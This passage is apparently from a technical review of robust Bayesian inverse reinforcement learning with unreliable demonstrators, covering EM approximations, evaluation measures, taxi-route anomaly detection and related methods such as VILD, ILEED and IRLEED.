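The left-hand term requires only the average α. The right-hand term is harder to compute because the average of a logarithm of a sum depends on the whole distribution of α and on the Q-values, which change with every candidate reward function. Zheng and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound by Bouchard that contains only αQ and its square, so E[α] and E[α²] for each demonstration are enough to score any reward function. Since the algorithm subtracts the bound, the score is never higher than the true one.

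How much accuracy this loses depends on how tight the bound is. Knowles and Minka compared several bounds of this kind in *Non-conjugate Variational Message Passing for Multinomial and Binary Regression*. They found that the quadratic bound's relative error grows with the number of options, and that it works best when the inputs are very uncertain. A grid world with four moves has few options, which helps limit the error, but the bound is weakest once the algorithm is fairly sure of α, because little uncertainty remains. Their tests gave each option its own independent uncertainty, whereas here a single α scales all of them, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

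The version of the bound that Knowles and Minka describe starts from an inequality with an adjustable number c:

ln Σ exp(x_b) ≤ c + Σ ln(1 + exp(x_b − c))

The formula in the paper by Zheng and colleagues has no c, which amounts to setting c = 0. This matters when all the Q-values are negative, as they are when every road has a cost. Take two actions with αQ equal to −10 and −13. The left side is −9.95, and the right side is −9.60 with the best c. With c = 0, the right side is slightly above 0, so the bound is off by about 10. Adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state also changes this bound, although it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If the code follows the printed formula, the general level of the Q-values therefore affects the score, even though the behaviour provides no information about that level.

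Quadrature could replace the inner loop, the sampling and the bound in robust Bayesian IRL. It computes an average by adding up the function being averaged at a well-chosen set of points, which is easy here because each demonstration has only one unknown, γ, for a given reward function. Knowles and Minka recommend quadrature for single-variable averages. On ten synthetic regression problems, it led to a better solution than the quadratic bound in seven cases and made little difference in the other three. However, the M-step would have to repeat the sum for every demonstration each time it evaluates a new reward function, whereas the bound needs only the two stored numbers.

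### Updating the reward with Policy Walk

The M-step finds the new reward function with Policy Walk, the random walk that Ramachandran and Amir designed for ordinary Bayesian IRL. Policy Walk lays a grid over the possible reward functions and starts from a random point on it. At each step it picks a neighbouring point and compares the posterior probabilities of the two reward functions. If the new one is more probable, the walk moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new posterior probability divided by the current one, so it can leave a peak. In the robust version, the score based on the bound replaces the usual log-likelihood.

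Each comparison requires the Q-values of the new reward function. As long as the current policy remains optimal, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards and quick to calculate. Otherwise the algorithm updates the policy with policy iteration, a standard planning method that improves a policy until no change makes it better. This usually takes only a few steps when it starts from the old policy.

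Policy Walk returns the average of the reward functions it has visited, while a standard M-step would return the single best one. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average because the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks, so the highest peak may not be representative. However, an average of several peaks can score lower than any of them, and the E-step and the bound are approximate too. EM's guarantee that no round makes the data less probable therefore no longer applies, so evidence that the algorithm converges has to come from experiments.

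### What it costs

Zheng and colleagues give the computational complexity of one EM round as O(KM + N), where K is the number of demonstrations, M the number of inner updates for each demonstration, and N the number of steps in the random walk. They found that importance sampling needs fewer than 80 samples on average for a stable estimate and that the inner loop usually converges in fewer than 10 rounds. A typical E-step therefore needs at most about 800 evaluations of q(γ) per demonstration. Each evaluation takes little computation because the Q-values stay fixed throughout the E-step.

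The formula understates the computation the random walk needs, because it counts each step as one unit however many states there are. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) describe planning as the main obstacle for Bayesian IRL, since the algorithm may have to solve a planning problem thousands of times. They compared how long Policy Walk and their own method, ValueWalk, take to produce one effective sample, meaning the equivalent of one independent draw. Successive points on the Policy Walk are so similar that it takes many of them to make one effective sample.

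| States in the grid world | Policy Walk, seconds per effective sample | ValueWalk, seconds per effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 9.00 | 0.71 |
| 144 | 246.43 | 0.77 |

At the last rate, 100 effective samples take almost seven hours, and robust Bayesian IRL has to run a new walk in every EM round. The times depend on the hardware and the code, but their growth with the number of states is a concern for any road network of realistic size. Taxi data require even more computation, because Zheng and colleagues have to plan separately for each destination under the shared road costs.

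ValueWalk avoids most of the planning by proposing Q-values and calculating the rewards that would produce them, which only requires subtracting the discounted value of what comes next. It also uses the slope of the posterior to make larger, better-aimed moves. The slope explains part of the speedup, since a version of Policy Walk that uses it needed 18 seconds at 144 states. Bajgar and colleagues mention that Bayesian IRL can accommodate sparse noise as a model of behaviour, but their method uses a single α for all the data. One could probably extend it to sample every α together with the Q-values, which would make EM unnecessary.

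Larger models call for a different shortcut. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use EM to fine-tune language models on comparisons in which an annotator marks the better of two answers. Let r be the probability that this annotator's labels are correct, and p the probability that the marked answer really is better according to the current model. The E-step then gives the probability that the label is correct:

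w = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − r))

If the annotator is right 90% of the time but the model gives the marked answer only a 10% chance of being better, w is one half. The M-step trains the language model with these weights and sets each annotator's r to the average w of their labels. Going through the whole data set after every training update would take too much computation, so Cao and colleagues update r a little after each small batch, using only the labels in that batch. As a result, r always lags somewhat behind the model. The language model supplies p directly, so no separate planning step is needed.

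### The starting reward

EM improves whatever solution it starts from, so it can get stuck if it starts from a bad one. In the example with ten people, if the algorithm starts at a gap of −1, meaning B is better, it gives the tenth person a 99.8% chance of being reliable. It gives each of the five people who always chose A a 2% chance, and each of the four who slipped once a 5% chance. The refit therefore relies mainly on the tenth person and lowers the gap further. After two rounds the gap is −3.8, and it continues towards minus infinity. If the algorithm starts at −0.5 instead, it recovers and ends at 3.07.

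In this case one can detect the failure afterwards, because the data are about 10²⁴ times more probable under the good solution than under the bad one. Running EM from several starting points and keeping the most probable result would solve the problem, but each run repeats the computationally intensive search for rewards.

This remedy doesn't always work. *LiMIIRL* (2021) studies a related problem in which demonstrators have different goals, and EM groups their demonstrations while learning a reward function for each group. The paper compared random starting points with ones found by first clustering the demonstrations by similarity. Both led to solutions with equivalent likelihood, but the clustered start reduced one error measure by 90% and another by 45%. Choosing between the solutions by likelihood would therefore not have favored the better one. The clustered start also cut the number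 of EM rounds by about 80% and the running time by about 75%, so clustering first can save more time than it takes.

There are also theoretical reasons for caution about EM, which is commonly used to fit mixtures of Gaussians, where each data point comes from one of several bell-shaped clusters. In *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proved that with three or more clusters, EM can stop at solutions arbitrarily worse than the best one, even if the clusters are well separated and the data unlimited. From random starting points, the chance of ending at a bad solution approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of clusters grows. The theorem doesn't show how often robust Bayesian IRL, the method of Zheng and colleagues, would fail, because that method solves a different problem. The problem is easier in that there is only one reward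 function to find and the model of a completely unreliable demonstrator, random choice, is fixed in advance. But the reward function has a value for every state, and the Q-values depend on all of them, which makes it harder to fit.

No amount of data from comparisons between answers can show whether the annotators are mostly right or mostly wrong, because reversing all of the model's preferences and replacing every r with 1 − r leaves the probability of the observed labels unchanged. Cao and colleagues start every r between 0.5 and 1, which favours the solution in which annotators are mostly right. Early in training the model's p is close to one half, so w is close to r and the first updates follow the starting values.

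They also prove that repeated updates recover each annotator's true reliability, assuming unlimited data and a model whose preference probabilities already match the true ones, at least some of which must differ from one half. The proof therefore shows that EM finds the right reliabilities when given the right preferences. It does not establish whether EM can find both from a poor start.

Zheng and colleagues' published algorithm starts with a reward function R₀ but doesn't specify how to choose it. Setting all rewards to zero is one reasonable choice. All Q-values are then equal, so no action counts for or against anyone's reliability, and every demonstration gets the same weight in the first M-step. In the example, this start gives a gap of 1.8 after one round, which then grows to 3.07. It works because most of the people choose well. If nine people, rather than one, always chose B, the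 same start would lead EM to rate those nine as reliable and the others as random.

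## Tests on grid worlds and taxi routes

Zheng and colleagues tested robust Bayesian IRL on simulated demonstrators in grid worlds with known rewards, and on taxi trips in Shenzhen, for which the true rewards are unknown. They presented the results as graphs, and their text mostly gives only the ranking of the methods.

### Simulated demonstrators

In the grid worlds, every cell has a penalty, and the agent tries to reach a terminal cell with the smallest total penalty. Zheng and colleagues used boards of several sizes and drew the rewards from a Gaussian, N(0, 100). They describe these rewards as negative, although half the draws from this distribution would be positive, and they don't explain how they handled those. If 100 is the variance, a typical cell's penalty is about 8.

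They then generated trajectories with the softmax model. For a random 10% of trajectories, they drew α from Beta(10, 90) (mean 0.1), and for the rest from Beta(90, 10) (mean 0.9). Both distributions have a standard deviation of only 0.03, so the trajectories fall into a careful group and a careless group, with almost none in between.

With costs of this size, Q-value gaps of around 10 should be common. At that gap, even a careless demonstrator (α = 0.1) picks the better of two actions 73% of the time, while a careful one (α = 0.9) picks the worse action about once in 8,000 choices. The careless tenth of demonstrators therefore makes over 99% of the mistakes.

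Careless trajectories badly distort the estimates of a method that assumes all demonstrators are equally reliable. If every trajectory contains the same number of such choices, the better action makes up 97.3% of the data, and a softmax model with α fixed at 1 estimates a gap of 3.6, instead of the 9 it would estimate without the careless trajectories. The error could be larger in practice, because each trajectory continues until it reaches a terminal cell. Careless agents wander, so they probably contribute more than a tenth of the recorded actions.

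Zheng and colleagues compared three methods. The first was robust Bayesian IRL with a Laplace prior, β² = 1.5 and η = 0.5. The second replaced the Laplace prior with a Gaussian prior that had the same density at γ = 0. The third was plain Bayesian IRL with α = 1 for every demonstrator.

### Four measures

Reward error is the mean squared difference between the learned and true rewards. It depends on the scale of the rewards, so an estimate that halves every reward but is otherwise correct gets a poor score.

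Action-ranking quality looks at the policy instead. Zheng and colleagues used discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure from research on search engines. In each state they ranked the actions by their true Q-values and checked how much probability the learned reward function gives to the actions near the top. If pᵢ is the learned probability of the action that truly ranks i-th, the usual formula is

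DCG = Σ pᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.06 and 0.04 to four actions, ordered from truly best to worst, its DCG is 0.87. Swapping the probabilities of the top two actions lowers DCG to 0.69. DCG reaches its maximum of 1 only when the best action has all the probability, so a model also scores higher for being confident when the two best actions are almost equal.

The reliability ratio is the average estimated α of the reliable trajectories divided by that of the anomalous ones. Zheng and colleagues treat a higher ratio as better, but the true ratio in their data is about 9. A method that estimated 0.99 for the reliable group and 0.01 for the anomalous group would have a ratio of 99 and would rank above a method that got the ratio right.

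Detection AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the estimated α separates reliable trajectories from anomalous ones. For every threshold on α, the curve plots the share of anomalous trajectories that fall below it against the share of reliable ones that do. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen reliable trajectory has a higher estimated α than a randomly chosen anomalous one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

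Plain Bayesian IRL has no α for each trajectory, so Zheng and colleagues instead scored each trajectory by the average probability of its actions under the learned reward function. This score works for AUC but not for the ratio. The table below shows why, using ten choices between two actions whose Q-values are known to differ by 10, with η = 1 for simplicity.

| Trajectory | Average α, Laplace prior | Average α, Gaussian prior | Average action probability |
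|---|---|---|---|
| Ten right | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Seven right, three wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Ratio | 11 | 6 | 1.4 |

All three scores rank the good trajectory above the bad one, so they would do equally well on AUC, but their ratios differ by a factor of eight. A low ratio for plain Bayesian IRL is therefore weak evidence of whether it can recognise bad trajectories. The higher ratio for the Laplace prior doesn't prove better detection either, since the careless group's true α of about 0.1 lies between the two estimates.

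### Results on the grids

Robust Bayesian IRL did best on all four measures, and plain Bayesian IRL did poorly on all four. The Gaussian version could tell noisy trajectories from reliable ones but did worse than the Laplace version. On one board, Zheng and colleagues also tracked detection across EM rounds, and they report that the Laplace version was significantly better.

The advantage over plain Bayesian IRL is believable, because a careless tenth of the demonstrations can strongly shrink the estimated gaps. The advantage over the Gaussian version is harder to explain. When ten or more actions share an α, the two priors should rank trajectories almost identically, as they do in the table. The difference may come from errors in α and in the reward reinforcing each other during EM, or from η. The paper doesn't separate these two possible causes.

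The simulated demonstrators also follow exactly the choice rule that the algorithm assumes, with one α for each trajectory. This is a fair first test of whether the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether those assumptions fit people, who may get lost in one district and drive perfectly in the next.

The priors, at least, did not match the data. Leaving η aside, they compare with the simulated demonstrators as follows.

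| Value of α | Simulated trajectories | Laplace prior | Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | almost none | 35% | 42% |
| above 0.8 | 90% | 44% | 53% |

Under the Laplace prior, the expected number of very unreliable trajectories is twice the actual number, and under the Gaussian prior it is half. So Zheng and colleagues did not simply sample the data from the prior they favoured.

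They chose β² and η "after careful tuning" but don't say on which data or by which measure. If they picked the values with the lowest reward error on these boards, they used the true rewards, which nobody has in practice. The tuning also helped the methods unequally. The width of the Gaussian prior followed from the β chosen for the Laplace prior, so the Gaussian version may never have had a setting that suited it.

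The contamination rate was 10% throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much contamination robust Bayesian IRL can tolerate, or whether it loses accuracy on clean data. The student experiment by Perdikis suggests that a method that doesn't account for noise may be little affected at this rate. In it, the reward deviation of plain maximum-entropy IRL rose roughly linearly with the share of anomalous trajectories, which would put the deviation at about 8% at 10% contamination. But that experiment used a different algorithm and reward scale.

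### Taxi trips in Shenzhen

For the second test, Zheng and colleagues selected over 3,000 taxi trajectories from a region of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. They wanted to infer the hidden cost of each segment for a driver with a passenger on board. They held out 15% of the trajectories for testing, none from vacant taxis. In the training data, most trips carried passengers, but 10% were either vacant or obvious detours that people had labelled by hand.

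Zheng and colleagues used the labels to assemble the training data and to score the detection, but the algorithm learned without them. They chose to make bad trips a tenth of the data, the same rate as in the grid worlds. They also reused the grid-world values of β² and η without tuning them again on the taxi data, which is a point in the method's favour.

Vacant trips count as anomalies because their drivers have a different goal, finding passengers. They are also probably easy to spot, because the model treats the place where each trajectory ends as its destination and measures how efficiently the driver got there. A taxi that circles the station until it finds a passenger will look very inefficient. A dishonest driver who adds two minutes to a trip is much harder to detect, but a person could see the detours in this test at a glance.

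Nobody knows the true road costs, so Zheng and colleagues measured how well each method predicted the held-out trips. They calculated the probability of every turn under the learned costs with α = 1, averaged these probabilities over the trip, and took the negative logarithm, so lower scores are better. The scores for robust Bayesian IRL cluster around 0.04, which corresponds to an average probability of 96% for the turns that drivers actually took. The other two methods scored worse overall, and Zheng and colleagues call the difference significant.

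A value of 0.04 is weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it seems, because any model predicts the next segment perfectly when a segment has only one exit. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm also hides large errors. A trip with 24 certain turns and one that the model considers almost impossible still scores 0.04. The more usual measure, which averages the logarithms, would give 0.64 if that one turn had a probability of one in ten million.

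Averaging the probabilities also rewards overconfidence. Suppose drivers take the main road 90% of the time. A model that gives the main road a probability of 90% gets an average of 0.82, but a model that wrongly gives it 100% gets 0.90. A method that discounts slips learns larger gaps and makes more confident predictions, so it would tend to score higher on this measure whether or not those gaps are correct. Averaging the logarithms would penalize the overconfident model severely.

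Zheng and colleagues conclude from the result that sparse noise is quite common in real routing data. The experiment can't support this, because they set the share of anomalous trips themselves. Measuring how common such noise is would require running the method on an unfiltered sample of trips and inspecting those it rates as unreliable.

In another test, using training sets from four different days, Robust Bayesian IRL again had the best AUC for detecting the vacant trips. Four days is a small sample, but the result makes it less likely that the advantage was an accident of one data set.

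In the last test, Zheng and colleagues varied β² from 0.5 to 4.0. AUC changed little over most of this range but may fall when β² gets large, which they attribute to a prior that tolerates less noise. The range covers very different beliefs, since the Laplace prior puts 34% of its probability on values of α below 0.1 when β² = 0.5 and only 5% when β² = 4.0. The stability of AUC is reassuring because users would have to guess β². However, the test covers only AUC, so the road costs could still have changed. They don't report a similar test for η.

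Both experiments judge whole trajectories, so neither shows how well the version with one α per action works.

### What a good AUC can hide

AUC depends only on how the detector ranks trajectories, so it does not change with the share of anomalies in the data. That makes it convenient for comparing methods, but a user has to pick a threshold and accept the resulting false alarms. When anomalies are rare, flagging even a small fraction of the good trajectories can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

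In *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh and Iyengar (2019) learned a reward function for each of ten people from their GPS tracks, then mixed in tracks from other people and flagged the tracks with unusually low reward. The averages below show the size of the problem and are for the version of their detector that does not use its uncertainty estimate.

| Share of anomalies in the test data | Anomalies caught (recall) | Flagged tracks that were anomalies (precision) |
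|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 16% |
| 10% | 85% | 31% |

These figures imply that the detector flagged a bit more than a fifth of the normal tracks in both cases. Its ability to separate the groups barely changed, but its precision fell by half when anomalies became half as common. Joining the 10% result to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area under the curve of about 0.82, which looks respectable even though more than two-thirds of the detector's alarms were wrong.

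How much this matters depends on the use. For learning road costs from a set of 3,000 trips, losing a fifth of the good trips is acceptable if it removes most of the bad ones. Zheng and colleagues also suggest using their method, robust Bayesian IRL, to find fraudulent taxi drivers. For that use, a method with 31% precision would accuse about two honest drivers for every dishonest one. They report no precision or recall, so we can't tell from their results whether robust Bayesian IRL would do better.

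The results also depend on what counts as an anomaly. Oh and Iyengar knew of no public set of GPS trajectories with labelled anomalies, so they defined the anomalies themselves. In a second test, on taxis in Porto, they counted trips of more than 50 minutes as anomalies and cropped them so that the detector couldn't identify them by length alone. The same detector had a precision of 92% but caught only 57% of the anomalies. An AUC for vacant taxis in Shenzhen therefore can't be compared with a result for long trips in Porto.

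### Later work by others

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the 2014 results. Perdikis took the idea of sparse noise from the 2014 paper but tested only an algorithm that ignores it. Oh and Iyengar, writing five years after the Shenzhen test, do not cite the paper and believed they were the first to use IRL for anomaly detection. In their tests, their method outperformed detectors that learn no reward function, such as a neural network trained to reconstruct normal tracks. Zheng and colleagues did not compare their method with such detectors, although they cite iBAT, an earlier system for finding anomalous taxi trips.

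Others have since pursued the same aim. Li, Shehab and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-robust inverse reinforcement learning and reward-based detection of anomalous driving behaviors*, present a method that learns one reward function for the majority of drivers while identifying the outliers. Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss this method among earlier IRL detectors but leave out robust Bayesian IRL. They reproduced only the method of Oh and Iyengar, explaining that comparisons are difficult because most of the code in this area is not public. Anyone adding robust Bayesian IRL to such a comparison would have to rebuild it from the paper and decide for themselves which reward function to start from and whether the prior contains β or β².

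## Reliability estimated per demonstrator

Robust Bayesian IRL estimates the reliability of each trajectory separately, even when one driver produced a hundred of them. Many data sets record who produced what, since taxis have licence numbers and websites have user accounts. A method with this information can give demonstrator i a single reliability weight, β_i, and use all of that person's actions to estimate it. (This β_i is unrelated to the β in the Laplace prior.)

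Pooling a person's actions makes smaller differences in reliability detectable. Suppose action A's Q-value is 3 higher than action B's, and one driver has β = 1 while another has β = 0.5. The first driver chooses B about 5% of the time and the second about 18%. Ten choices by the second driver typically favour β = 0.5 over β = 1 by only 3 to 1, which a prior could easily outweigh. With a hundred choices, the ratio is typically about 180,000 to 1.

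The drawback of estimating reliability per demonstrator is that everything a person does gets the same weight. If the careful driver makes 19 normal trips and one on which he always chooses B, with ten choices per trip, the best-fitting β for all 20 trips is about 0.75, which discounts the bad trip by only a quarter and the good trips by just as much. Driver numbers would probably not have helped much with the vacant trips in the Shenzhen data either, since the same taxi alternates between vacant and occupied.

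A driver's identity is outside information that somebody has to record, but it isn't a quality label, because it doesn't show whether the person drives well. It adds nothing if each driver contributes only one trajectory.

### Hierarchical Bayesian IRL

Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimated α instead of fixing it, but they used one α for the whole data set. They gave it a gamma prior, in practice an exponential distribution with mean 1. They gave each reward a Gaussian prior with uncertain mean and variance, to reduce the effect of a poor guess about typical rewards. They then used gradient ascent to find the most probable combination of α and rewards.

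On a 24×24 grid with optimal demonstrators, the estimated α rose far above 1, and the learned policies lost less reward than those of Bayesian IRL with α fixed at 1. The method also did best when the demonstrators chose at random among all actions within a set distance of the best one. But when the demonstrators could plan only a few steps ahead, no tested method did better than the demonstrators. Choi and Kim explain that these demonstrators act optimally up to their planning horizon and randomly beyond it, which no constant α can represent.

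A shared α can't favour one demonstrator over another. Choi and Kim tested a shared α on 1,861 real trips by 20 taxis in San Francisco. With about 93 trips per taxi, they had enough data to try a separate α for each taxi, but they fitted a single α to all the trips. It still predicted the drivers' routes better than the fixed value did.

A side result from Choi and Kim also matters for robust Bayesian IRL, whose M-step returns the average of many reward functions. In a chain of five states, they centred the prior on the true rewards and supplied the optimal action for every state. The average reward function still led to a wrong action in one state, because it averages in many that contradict the data. The most probable reward function gave the right policy.

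### VILD: a separate noise model for each person

Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019), in *VILD*, did give each demonstrator a separate model. They wanted to learn from a mix of experts and amateurs without confidence scores, rankings or a set of expert demonstrations. In their model, everyone knows the right action. At each step demonstrator k picks an action a from the optimal policy, but may carry out a different action u, with a probability that depends on k. The model of one recorded step is

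∫ exp(r(s,a)) · p(u | s, a, k) da

Here r is the reward function, and p(u | s, a, k) describes how demonstrator k distorts the intended action. The algorithm learns both together.

The estimated noise determines how much weight each demonstrator's actions receive. Suppose that, in a one-step task, exp(r) is a bell curve with variance 1 around the best steering angle. An expert executes the intended angle exactly, and an amateur adds Gaussian error with variance 9. The recorded angles then have variance 1 for the expert and 10 for the amateur, so it takes ten of the amateur's actions to estimate the best angle as precisely as one of the expert's. A method that ignores this noise would weight all the actions equally.

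The integral is hard to compute when there are many states and actions, so VILD replaces it with a lower bound that standard reinforcement-learning methods can optimise. When it updates the reward, it also samples more often from demonstrators with high estimated expertise. Tangkaratt and colleagues report that VILD significantly outperformed existing methods on simulated continuous-control tasks.

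### ILEED: estimated expertise without a reward function

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, learn a policy directly, with no reward function. Their method, ILEED, assumes that demonstrator i follows a good policy π with probability ρ and otherwise picks one of the n available actions at random:

P(a | s, i) = ρ · π(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/n

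The expertise ρ can depend on the state. ILEED describes each state by the skills it requires and each demonstrator by a level in each skill, then combines the two into a value of ρ between 0 and 1. The same person can therefore be rated an expert at washing dishes and a novice at vacuuming.

All the parameters come from maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions. Differentiating the logarithm of the formula shows how strongly an action pulls the policy towards itself:

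weight = ρ · π(a|s) / [ρ · π(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/n]

The weight is the probability that the action came from the policy and not from random choice. With four actions, one that the policy already gives a probability of 0.7 gets a weight of 0.96 if ρ = 0.9, and 0.24 if ρ = 0.1. An action with a probability of 0.01 under the policy gets a weight of only 0.26 even if ρ = 0.9. ILEED therefore gives less weight to unlikely actions as well as to poor demonstrators. It treats disastrous and harmless slips as equally likely, while the softmax model treats disastrous ones as less likely.

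The likelihood alone does not always determine the policy. If people choose A 80% of the time, they may all be experts following a best policy that chooses A 80% of the time, or the best policy may be to always choose A, with ρ = 0.6 for everyone. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can rule out the wrong explanation if it is given the skills each state requires and these overlap enough between states. In practice, ILEED also has to learn which skills each state requires.

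In a simulated task with moving obstacles and a maximum reward of 1, ILEED earned 0.91 when only one of ten demonstrators was competent. Behavioural cloning, which copies all demonstrators equally, earned 0.18. ILEED also earned more, 0.94 compared with 0.63, when all ten followed the good policy 99% of the time and there was nobody to discount. So part of the gain must come from something other than discounting bad demonstrators, perhaps the model's allowance for occasional random actions.

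The results on human data raise the same doubt. Six people of three skill levels had used a robot arm to place a nut on a rod, and Beliaev and colleagues trained on demonstrations from different groups of them. Among the methods that did not estimate expertise, behavioural cloning with memory performed best.

| Training data | Average success with cloning | Average success with ILEED |
|---|---|---|
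| One skill level (3 groups) | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Two skill levels (3 groups) | 67.5% | 71.3% |
| All three skill levels | 78.0% | 78.0% |

The gain is zero in the most mixed group, where it should be largest if it came from telling good demonstrators from bad ones. But the mixed groups also contain more data, which may have left less room for improvement, and each result averages only three training runs.

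ILEED recovered a known order of skill in chess. Beliaev and colleagues split players into five groups by rating and hid the ratings from the algorithm. Its estimates of expertise rose with each group, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest.

Only one experiment used expertise that varies by state. Three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The best demonstrator earned an average reward of 0.44, while ILEED earned 0.70 by combining the strengths of all three. In the other experiments, a single ρ per demonstrator worked just as well.

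### IRLEED: imprecise and biased demonstrators

A demonstrator can also be precise but wrong, like a driver who always avoids a fast road because he thinks it is slow. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model this alongside ordinary carelessness. Their method, IRLEED, describes the true reward as θ·f, a weighted sum of features f as in maximum-entropy IRL. Demonstrator i perceives a somewhat different reward and acts on it with limited precision:

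r_i = (θ + ε_i) · f

π_i(a|s) ∝ exp(β_i · Q_i(s,a))

The bias ε_i is the demonstrator's error about the weights, and the precision β_i can be any non-negative number. Q_i is the soft Q-value under the perceived reward r_i, meaning that it uses a smooth maximum over the next actions instead of the value of the best one. If ε_i = 0 and β_i = 1 for every demonstrator, the model reduces to maximum-entropy IRL.

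To fit the model, IRLEED compares two sets of feature counts for each demonstrator. F_i is the average in the person's recorded trajectories, and M_i is what the current model of that person would produce. The gradients of the log-likelihood are

for θ: Σ β_i · (F_i − M_i)

for ε_i: β_i · (F_i − M_i)

for β_i: (θ + ε_i) · (F_i − M_i)

The first gradient updates the shared reward as in maximum-entropy IRL, but gives more weight to precise people. The second adjusts one person's bias in the same way. The third compares the perceived reward the person earned with the amount expected under the model of that person. If the person earned less, the model overestimates their precision, so β_i falls.

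For example, let f be 1 for option A and 0 for option B, with θ = 3, ε_i = 0 and β_i = 1. The model then predicts that the person chooses A 95% of the time. If the person chooses A only 70% of the time, F_i − M_i is −0.25, which pushes θ and ε_i down with a strength of 0.25 each and β_i down with a strength of 0.76. The model can match the 70% rate by lowering only β_i to 0.28, which describes a careless person who knows the true reward, or by lowering only ε_i to −2.15, which describes a person who undervalues A.

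The algorithm alternates between computing each demonstrator's policy from the current θ, ε_i and β_i, which it simulates to obtain M_i, and updating the parameters with the gradients. In their grid-world tests, Beliaev and Pedarsani let θ converge before updating the biases and precisions, and went through this cycle twice. Each demonstrator needs a separate planning step, so the computation grows with the number of demonstrators.

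### Why plain IRL matches the average demonstrator

Beliaev and Pedarsani also prove that plain maximum-entropy IRL performs only as well as the average demonstrator, if everyone provides the same number of trajectories. This follows because the method matches the average feature counts in the data. The true reward is a weighted sum of those counts, so the policy earns

θ · (average of the demonstrators' counts) = average of the demonstrators' rewards

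This holds for the softmax policy that IRL fits. A policy that always chooses the best action under the learned reward function can do much better. In the example with ten people, the softmax policy fitted to everyone chooses A 86% of the time, like the average person, while a policy that always takes the best action chooses A every time.

They add that this average can't exceed what the softmax policy for the true θ earns. That is not true in general, because their model allows demonstrators with β_i above 1. If A is worth 1 more than B, the softmax policy for the true θ chooses A 73% of the time, while an unbiased demonstrator with β_i = 5 chooses it 99% of the time. A group of such demonstrators would earn more on average than that policy.

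### What the shared reward means

The likelihood does not determine θ. If we add any constant to a feature's weight in θ and subtract it from that weight in every ε_i, each θ + ε_i stays the same, and so do the predicted behaviour and the likelihood. In the extreme case, θ is zero and each person has a separate reward function. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge this case and discourage it with an L2 penalty, which grows with the squared size of the biases.

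The penalty selects a particular θ. Hold every β_i fixed and write the penalty as (λ/2)·Σ|ε_i|². At the best solution, the likelihood gradient for each ε_i must balance the pull of the penalty:

β_i · (F_i − M_i) = λ · ε_i

The gradient for θ is the sum of the left-hand sides over all demonstrators, and it must be zero. The biases therefore sum to zero, and θ equals the average of the perceived rewards. If three drivers act as if a tunnel were as bad as 4, 6 and 8 extra minutes of driving, the tunnel's penalty under θ is 6 minutes.

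This answer is right only if people's errors cancel. If the tunnel actually takes 3 minutes and all three drivers have heard the same false report of a traffic jam, θ is still 6. IRLEED can correct individual biases but cannot detect a shared one.

The penalty also affects how much precise people count. Let w_i measure how sharply demonstrator i's data determine the perceived reward. For the same amount of data, w_i grows roughly with the square of β_i. When there is only one feature and the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic, θ is a weighted average of the reward that best fits each person separately, with weights

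w_i · λ / (w_i + λ)

If a precise person has w = 100 and a careless one has w = 4, the precise person counts 23 times as much when λ = 1,000 but only 1.2 times as much when λ = 1. This is because a weak penalty lets each person's bias absorb whatever is unusual in their behaviour. A user who wants θ to reflect mainly the reliable people therefore needs a strong penalty, but that leaves less room to correct biases.

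If the β_i are also free, the penalty can't determine the scale. Doubling every β_i while halving θ and every ε_i leaves behaviour unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, and repeating this brings it ever closer to zero. Beliaev and Pedarsani's general version also penalises the product of β_i and r_i, but this rescaling doesn't change that product. The scale must then come from the starting values, the learning rates or when training stops.

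### How well IRLEED works

In the grid-world tests, five simulated demonstrators provided 40 trajectories each. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested 121 combinations of typical precision and bias, 100 times each. IRLEED improved on plain maximum-entropy IRL by 30.3% on average, and the gain was especially large for demonstrators who were precise but heavily biased.

The biases came from a distribution with mean zero, so they tended to cancel across people. The average of five such biases is typically 45% as large as a single one. This favours a method that learns an average of perceived rewards, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when everyone is biased in the same direction.

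The grid world was also the only setting in which they examined the recovered reward function. In the one data set they show, the demonstrators had visited one corner too often. Plain IRL overestimated that corner's reward, and IRLEED removed the error.

For larger tasks, IRLEED builds on inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), which learns a single Q-function instead of separate reward and policy models. One task was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with three demonstrators and 30 repetitions. The table shows each method's reward divided by the best demonstrator's when the methods could learn only from recorded data.

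| Demonstrators | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| imprecise and biased | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| imprecise, unbiased | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| precise but biased | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| precise and unbiased | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

When the methods could also train in the simulator, IRLEED scored 1.28 with imprecise and biased demonstrators, against 0.68 for IQ. On clean data the methods score about the same, so the extra parameters do little harm when every demonstrator is reliable. ILEED doesn't model bias and, as expected, scores poorly in both rows with biased demonstrators.

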